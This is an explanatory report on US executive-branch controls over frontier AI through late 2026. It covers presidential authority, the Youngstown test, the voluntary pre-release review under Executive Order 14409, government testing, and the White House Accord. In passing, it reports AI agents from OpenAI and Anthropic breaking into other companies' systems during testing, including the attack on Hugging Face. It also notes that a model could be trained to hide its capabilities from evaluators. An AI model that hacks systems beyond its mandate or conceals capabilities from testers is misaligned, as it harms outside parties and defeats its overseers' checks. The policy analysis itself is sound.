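# Executive-branch controls on frontier AI in the United States and the limits of developers' voluntary commitments

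## What the president can and cannot order AI developers to do

Executive-branch controls on frontier AI are the ways the US president and federal agencies restrict, test or influence the most capable AI systems without a new law from Congress. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. No single federal statute governs how these companies develop or deploy AI, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*. The executive branch therefore relies on powers that Congress granted for other purposes and on developers' voluntary commitments.

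A president can order federal officials to use their existing powers, some of which apply to AI developers, but has no general power to order a private company to stop training a model or to submit one for testing.

### Statutes, rules and executive orders

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto with two-thirds of each chamber. It can impose duties on private companies and punish violations with fines or prison terms. An agency rule is one that a department or agency writes to fill in the details of a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Companies must obey the rule because Congress authorised the agency to make it.

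An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Officials have to follow it, but a private company does only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over what the company does. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress by one of its research attorneys, treats this as settled law and adds that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Orders that rest only on the Constitution mostly concern foreign relations or the armed forces, where the president has powers of his own. A second guide from the Congressional Research Service, also titled *Executive Orders*, quotes a 1957 House committee report to the same effect: the orders govern officials and usually affect private individuals only indirectly.

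Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up voluntary government review of certain models before release, gives instructions to officials but not to developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, says that officials "shall" complete their tasks within 30 or 60 days, while developers "would be able to" offer their models for review. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the review provisions authorises a mandatory licence. That clause limits only the order's own scheme and doesn't remove any powers granted by statute. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic shut down access to two models because of a government directive under export-control powers.

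The president can give companies binding orders where Congress has delegated the power to do so. The Defense Production Act lets him require companies to put defence-related contracts first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 Trump used it to keep meat and poultry processors open during the pandemic. But Richards points out that before the president can use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met.

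A developer that wanted to challenge a presidential order would normally sue the agency that carried it out. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions. Courts can still set aside an agency's action under an order if that action conflicts with a statute.

Orders are also easy to undo. A president can revoke any predecessor's order, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on the day he returned to office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

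### The steel seizure and the three-part test

The leading case on the limits of presidential orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. When the United Steelworkers announced a strike during the Korean War, President Truman feared for the supply of steel and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's mills. The steel companies sued and won by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority, according to the summary in the National Constitution Center's edited version for students. Richards adds that Congress had considered allowing such seizures when it wrote its labour-disputes statute in 1947 but rejected the idea, which counted against Truman.

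Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate opinion by a justice who agreed with the result. Robert Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress had done:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His authority is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
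2. The president acts where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. He can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result is likely to turn on events more than on theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the matter lies beyond Congress's control.

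Jackson ruled out the first category for the steel seizure because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. He ruled out the second because Congress had already legislated on the seizure of private property in three ways, none of which Truman had used. The seizure therefore fell into the third category, and Truman lost the case.

If a president ordered every developer to obtain a federal licence before training a large model, government lawyers would first look for a statute that authorizes the order, which would place it in the first category. Without one, they would argue that the order belongs in the second category because Congress has passed no general law on AI and the danger is pressing.

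That argument has some force, since Jackson allowed that silence from Congress can invite a president to act, but the precedents are discouraging. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) the Court upheld presidential reservations of public land that no statute authorised, but it relied on at least 252 earlier orders that Congress had not objected to. No such series of orders exists for licensing AI models. Appealing to foreign affairs may not be enough to justify the order either. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) the Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress supplied the power. Black's majority opinion is even less favourable, since he regarded an order that sets new policy for private business as an attempt to legislate. A licensing requirement imposed by order alone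 would probably fail. Its chances would be worse if Congress passed a statute setting up a different system, because the order would then fall into the third category.

Jackson himself called these categories over-simplified, and the Court later described a spectrum from explicit authorisation to explicit prohibition. He also wrote that a president can often "win, as a political leader, what he cannot command under the Constitution". Much of what the government has obtained from frontier developers since 2023 fits that description.

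### From promise to prohibition

A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A binding control is a duty or prohibition that a public authority can enforce with penalties or an order. Several arrangements fall between a bare promise and an outright ban. A developer may promise to let the government test its models. It may also accept conditions in return for a federal contract, and these bind it for as long as it wants the business. A licensing requirement is stricter because it makes an activity unlawful until an agency permits it.

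These instruments also apply at different stages. A developer first trains a model, building it from data with large amounts of computing power. The developer then uses the model internally for testing and its own work, often for weeks or months before release. After release, customers abroad may gain access. Harm can occur at any of these stages.

| Instrument | Legal source | What it can reach | Used on a frontier developer? |
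|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | None beyond the developer's word | Any stage the developer agrees to include, from training onward | Yes: the July 2023 commitments and the September 2026 Accord |
| Promise with government testing | Agreement between developer and agency | Mainly release; internal use if the developer opens it to testers | Yes: testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Condition of a contract | Procurement statutes and the contract itself | The product the government buys, and the supplier's conduct at earlier stages if the terms say so | Yes: the government has used purchasing power against Anthropic |
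| Production or reporting order | Defense Production Act | Supplies for national defence; under Executive Order 14110, reports on training | Yes, for reports, until January 2025 |
| Export licence | Export-control statute and Commerce Department rules | Foreign access, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States | Yes: the June 2026 order to Anthropic |
| Licence to train or release at home | Would need a new statute | Training, internal use and release | No |
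| General prohibition | Would need a new statute | Any stage, as Congress chose | No |
| Enforcement after the fact | Criminal and consumer-protection statutes | Harm already done | Investigations |

Federal control is weakest over models that a company runs on its own computers for its own purposes. A developer can promise to control what its models do before release, and a contract can require it to. The export rules could apply when a foreign employee gains access to controlled technology, which the law calls a deemed export. Otherwise, no federal agency has a ready power to set safety conditions on internal use. Criminal law also applies, but it takes effect after the harm has occurred.

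A company that sells to the government, or needs its permission to serve foreign customers, has reasons to agree to official proposals even when they are legally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing on the June order, suggests that Congress consider how the forced suspension of Anthropic's model might affect the industry's compliance with a formally voluntary scheme. Slaughter and May's article gives developers a related reason to take part: voluntary standards may later become obligations, and early participants may help to shape them. None of this gives an agency grounds to penalise a developer that declines. The Congressional Research Service lists the lack of such a power among the gaps in the June scheme, along with criteria that may be too narrow and a review that may be too short.

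### The agencies that act

The Commerce Department decides on export licences, which gives it more direct control than any other agency over foreign access to a model. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with developers. Under earlier agreements, NIST was to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public disclosure of the testing and did not include other frontier developers.

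The main agency dealing with AI models' cyber capabilities is the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, a designation based on advanced cyber capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks. It can issue Binding Operational Directives to federal agencies, but these don't bind developers. The Treasury is responsible for forming a clearinghouse, voluntary for companies, where they and officials share what they know about software flaws.

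The June order instructs the Attorney General to prioritize the statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud where someone uses AI to break into a computer. Those statutes already applied, and an order could not have created them. Trump has cited this kind of enforcement as a reason developers can otherwise regulate themselves. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI," he said on 29 September, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

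The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. It may be able to act against a company that breaks a public safety promise if the promise misled customers, so even a voluntary commitment can have legal consequences. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (October 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more vigorously.

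FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the interagency task force that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The announcement gave no indication of the group's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, so any order compelling developers to act would still have to come from an agency with statutory power.

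### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names these reports as a source of the recent alarm. The break-ins happened during the developers' own testing. The main preventive federal safeguard at that stage was the developers' voluntary commitments, so the break-ins raised the question of whether those commitments were enough.

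The main events run as follows.

- July 2023: President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, with a further round in September.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
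- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409; Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a fundamental shift from his earlier hands-off approach.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the government directed it to cut off foreign nationals; the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, although Slaughter and May note that limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.
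- July 2026: OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
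- 3 December 2026: Administration officials met the Accord's signatories, who set target dates of 31 December and 31 January for its main steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

From January 2027, Democrats will have formal ways to put pressure on the executive branch as a result of their midterm wins. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) lists these as investigations, spending negotiations, legislation and the power to block the president's nominees. Bracy (2026) adds in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which they could use to demand documents from agencies and developers.

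Binding rules for developers are harder to obtain. Congress already has one candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as including internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. If it became law, officials enforcing it would be acting with Congress's authorization, Jackson's first category, and would no longer need a developer's consent. But Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and he said on the day of the Accord that he would never "stifle" the technology. If he vetoed such a law, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

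## Voluntary government review before a model is released

The main federal scheme for testing frontier models before release is the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Yet by the end of that month, OpenAI had limited its newest model to about 20 customers at the administration's request, and critics were calling the arrangement an informal licensing system.

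### The review in the order

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the review, which has four steps.

1. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose content and pass mark stay secret. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
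2. The NSA's director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to that access.
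4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which are organisations that receive the model early, mainly for cyber defence.

A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Early access is meant to give organizations such as banks and power companies some weeks to repair their systems before everyone else gets the model. In the same order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools.

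Because the threshold is secret, developers have a harder time planning. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the European Union AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners a two-week head start, the public would wait 44 days from the start of the review. The order sets no minimum period and no procedure for when testers find a serious danger.

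Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form the vulnerability clearinghouse. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, to confirm which flaws are real, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. Section 2(d) does not let the clearinghouse choose who may use a model.

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, also rules out permits and preclearance (official approval before a release). Section 5 preserves agencies' statutory powers, so the Commerce Department can still restrict a model under export law. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to sue officials who kept its model for 40 days instead of 30.

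### The May draft

Officials became alarmed in the spring about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company warned was adept at finding software flaws. An earlier version of the plan, which the White House was weighing by early May, went further and would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a system in which the government would see models first but could not block them. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on the plan.

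On 21 May Trump called off the signing because he feared that the order might weaken the American lead in AI, according to The Next Web. The outlet reports that the draft he rejected required a 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The order he signed twelve days later cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary for developers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials had spent weeks arguing over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

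Neither the signed order nor the draft amounts to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, and a statute gives the agency the power to refuse. The signed order doesn't require developers to submit a model or give the government the power to refuse one. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required submission. But a president would have needed a statute to impose that requirement, for the same reasons that Truman lost the steel case.

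### What CAISI's testers receive

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, works under separate agreements that predate the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

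News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Reducing or removing them lets testers find out what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyber risks, and specialists from other agencies may join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also provide for joint research and for assessments after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

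Developers still decide what to give testers. Neither Tom's Hardware nor News Ghana reports that testers have any right to inspect training data, company records or a model that a developer withholds. Officials also did not disclose which models they had tested or what had changed in the renegotiated agreements, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul.

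CAISI also has few resources for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to a November Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

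Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre (by then renamed CAISSI to include the word "superintelligence") to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress its findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, and the centre has little protection against political interference because it has no statute of its own. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but Tom's Hardware noted in May that none had passed.

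The order leaves the relation between the two kinds of testing open and gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

In late June, before the new review existed, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and that officials had stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

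OpenAI began a limited preview two days later. Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only informed officials. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected at most a staggered release, without official approval of each customer.

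According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the process consisted of OpenAI sharing customers' names and the government giving feedback. If so, officials did not need a formal veto, because a company that hopes for a wide release within weeks has good reason to drop a customer they object to.

OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that it did not want government control over access to become the "long-term default", because such control keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had accepted the limit because it considered this the "strongest path" to broad availability while it worked with officials on a repeatable procedure.

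OpenAI also reported that Sol fell below the "critical" level of cyber danger in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. None of these accounts includes the results of the government's own tests, so outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction was necessary.

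OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, ending the restriction 13 days after the preview began, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google announced later that month that it had also given the government a cyber version of its Gemini 3.5 Flash before release.

In mid-July CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies already gave selected partners early access to cyber models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. Under the new arrangement they would need government approval for their partner lists, according to the summary in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC's source said approval would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that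 the White House had launched that week.

A White House official denied it, saying, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

The GPT-5.6 preview makes CNBC's report plausible, since officials had just reviewed a customer list. But the claim about Gold Eagle comes from one unnamed person. If that person is right, the administration has given a clearinghouse for software flaws power over access to models, although the order mentions no such power. Even under section 3(b), on trusted partners, the government only collaborates with developers that have chosen to take part.

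### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to those three and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller ones. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

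Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day itself, gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer or an approved service. The framework defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
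- Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. It states that nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

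This definition differs from the order's. It leaves out open models, which the order does not exempt, but its reference to national security risks could include more than cyber capabilities. The terms may also change. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models later.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in September companies still had no settled answer on how to approach the government, who would examine their models or which models the framework covered. One source summarised the definition of covered models as officials telling the industry "you know what I mean". The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

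Officials have defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in Mitchell's article that the government may have good reason to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction is sound, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to perform well on them or to hide what it can do, whereas a published timetable and a list of responsible offices would reveal very little.

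Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right also called for the document's publication.

Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Only a handful of companies heard the terms, and the others could not tell whether their models qualified or whether they could submit one if they wanted to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers of open models disagree about how their exclusion will affect them. It may help them catch up with the leaders because they face fewer obstacles, but it may hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

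### How voluntary the review is

The order provides no penalty for refusing, so the question is what else the government could do to a developer that declines.

The government's strongest tool is export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI's limited preview. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the action as, in effect, a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers. The government is also a large customer, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials had therefore recently acted against OpenAI's main rival in two ways when OpenAI received the government's request.

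Developers may also expect rewards for taking part. The law firm Steptoe suggested that participants might face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government more quickly. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Several critics say the United States already has a licensing system in effect. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "backdoor" licensing, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press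 and carried in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

"Voluntary in name only" fairly describes the position of a company with a closed model of Mythos-like capability in June 2026, but it is unproven as a description of the August framework. OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked, and the Anthropic case gave it reason to think that refusing could harm it. But no one has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and it described its own restriction as voluntary. The scheme puts little direct pressure on developers of open models, because the framework leaves them out. None of these accounts describes a developer that refused a request, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen if one did.

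An informal request also gives the developer less legal protection than an order does. A company can ask a court whether the statute allows a Commerce Department order, but a court has much less to review when the company has agreed to a request. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system with no published criteria and no appeal would let officials favour some companies over others.

### What the review misses

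The largest gap is models that a developer uses only internally. The order's review begins when a developer plans to give a model to others, and officials have asked for versions nearly ready for release. By then the developer may have run the model for months. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved an unreleased model. Nolan reads the reported limit on employee access as a restriction on the developer's own staff while the government evaluates a model. Even on that reading, the limit would last at most 30 days and apply only to models the company chose to submit.

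Another weakness is that the order provides no second review if a developer retrains a released model, connects it to new tools or loosens its safeguards. CAISI can test released models, but only under its agreements.

The order also defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would not be covered. CAISI's tests partly fill this gap, and the August framework might too, depending on what officials mean by national security risks.

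The framework does not cover open models, including Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had matched or beaten the leading American models on at least one independent test. A voluntary American review could hardly apply to Chinese models anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

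A bill in Congress would close some of these gaps. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

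| Arrangement | Models | Time for review | Risks | Can officials hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber | No |
| August framework, as Axios reports it | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | 30 days before release | National security, undefined | No |
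| CAISI agreements | Those a developer submits | No fixed period reported | Cyber, biological, chemical | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered foundation models, again after substantial modification | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Generally yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |

The bill would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which limits the harm a slow or understaffed agency could do. But MeriTalk describes the duty as beginning before release or deployment, and does not mention models that a company keeps for its own use.

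## The White House Accord and the task force that oversees it

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising to control and check their models after release and also during training, which the pre-release review does not cover. No government official takes part in those checks. Each company sets its own controls, hires its own auditor and receives the auditor's report. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, follows the companies' progress but has no power of its own to compel it.

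### How the White House arrived at a voluntary accord

In late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Trump said that the White House was considering controls on AI. Over the next two months it produced only voluntary ones. On 4 August officials presented the framework for pre-release review to the main developers. Nolan describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models. In September Trump said he would set up a task force on AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

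Several industry leaders asked Washington for federal regulation, which Trump ruled out, El Cronista reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the loudest voice for pacing the development of frontier models. Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

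On 29 September Trump had lunch with the companies' executives at the White House to discuss safety, the industry's growth and the construction of data centres, and they signed the Accord at the end of the meeting. Crowell & Moring see a change of direction from June, when the White House wanted officials to scrutinise models before release, to September, when it endorsed what Trump called "self-policing". Both schemes are voluntary, so the main change is in who examines the models. The NSA and other agencies do so under the June order, while under the Accord the developer does so with help from a firm it hires.

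Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, made "super intelligence" the administration's term for AI and gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of it, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### The four layers

The Accord fills a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes nearly all of it. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then accept four "layers of controls and audits":

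1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problem.
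3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** The committee oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard points out that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories promise only to meet and "establish standards and best practices".

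The auditor reports to the board committee. Nothing in the Accord entitles the government, customers or the public to see the report. If the auditor finds that a control has failed, the committee must make sure the company repairs it, but there is no deadline. The company does not have to stop training the model, delay its release or warn anyone outside.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company satisfy the Accord with either one. An evaluator tests a model, for example by giving it hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An auditor examines a company's procedures and records. An evaluator might never look at the security logs, and an auditor might never test the model.

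Whichever outsider the company hires assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer requires staff to review alerts about its test agents within a week, an auditor could confirm that they always do and report no fault, even though an agent might break into another company's network in an afternoon. In a stricter audit, the auditor would also assess whether a week is soon enough.

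The promise about hacking is narrower than it looks for a similar reason. The companies commit to having controls intended to stop their models from hacking. If an agent broke into someone else's system anyway, its developer could reply that it had robust controls that failed. The break-in alone would not show that the developer had violated the Accord.

The board committee may be the most useful of the four. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Under the Accord, an internal team with such concerns would report to directors as well as to the executives who want to release the model. This helps only if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive, and the Accord does not define "independent".

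### Signatories and legal force

El Cronista lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The White House's December statement about the Accord lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both develop AI models and sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it still faces some federal scrutiny. Meta signed the Accord but was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. The August review framework also excludes open models of the kind Meta has often released, so the Accord may cover more of Meta's work than either of those arrangements.

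Officials announced no means of enforcing the promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which six developers promise to let outsiders assess their controls. Duball notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission out of his list of agencies that could deal with misuse. Five days later, however, he made its chairman one of the leaders of the new task force.

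The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in binding rules once AI has advanced further, but this wording does not commit anyone, including Trump, to support a bill. They also said they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them, and called them "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". Supporters of legislation can point out that six developers have endorsed the steps in writing, which makes it harder for the companies to argue later that the steps are unworkable.

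### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on Truth Social, surprising Congress and much of the industry. Jay Clayton chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Mint reports that Michael was formerly Uber's chief business officer and that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm.

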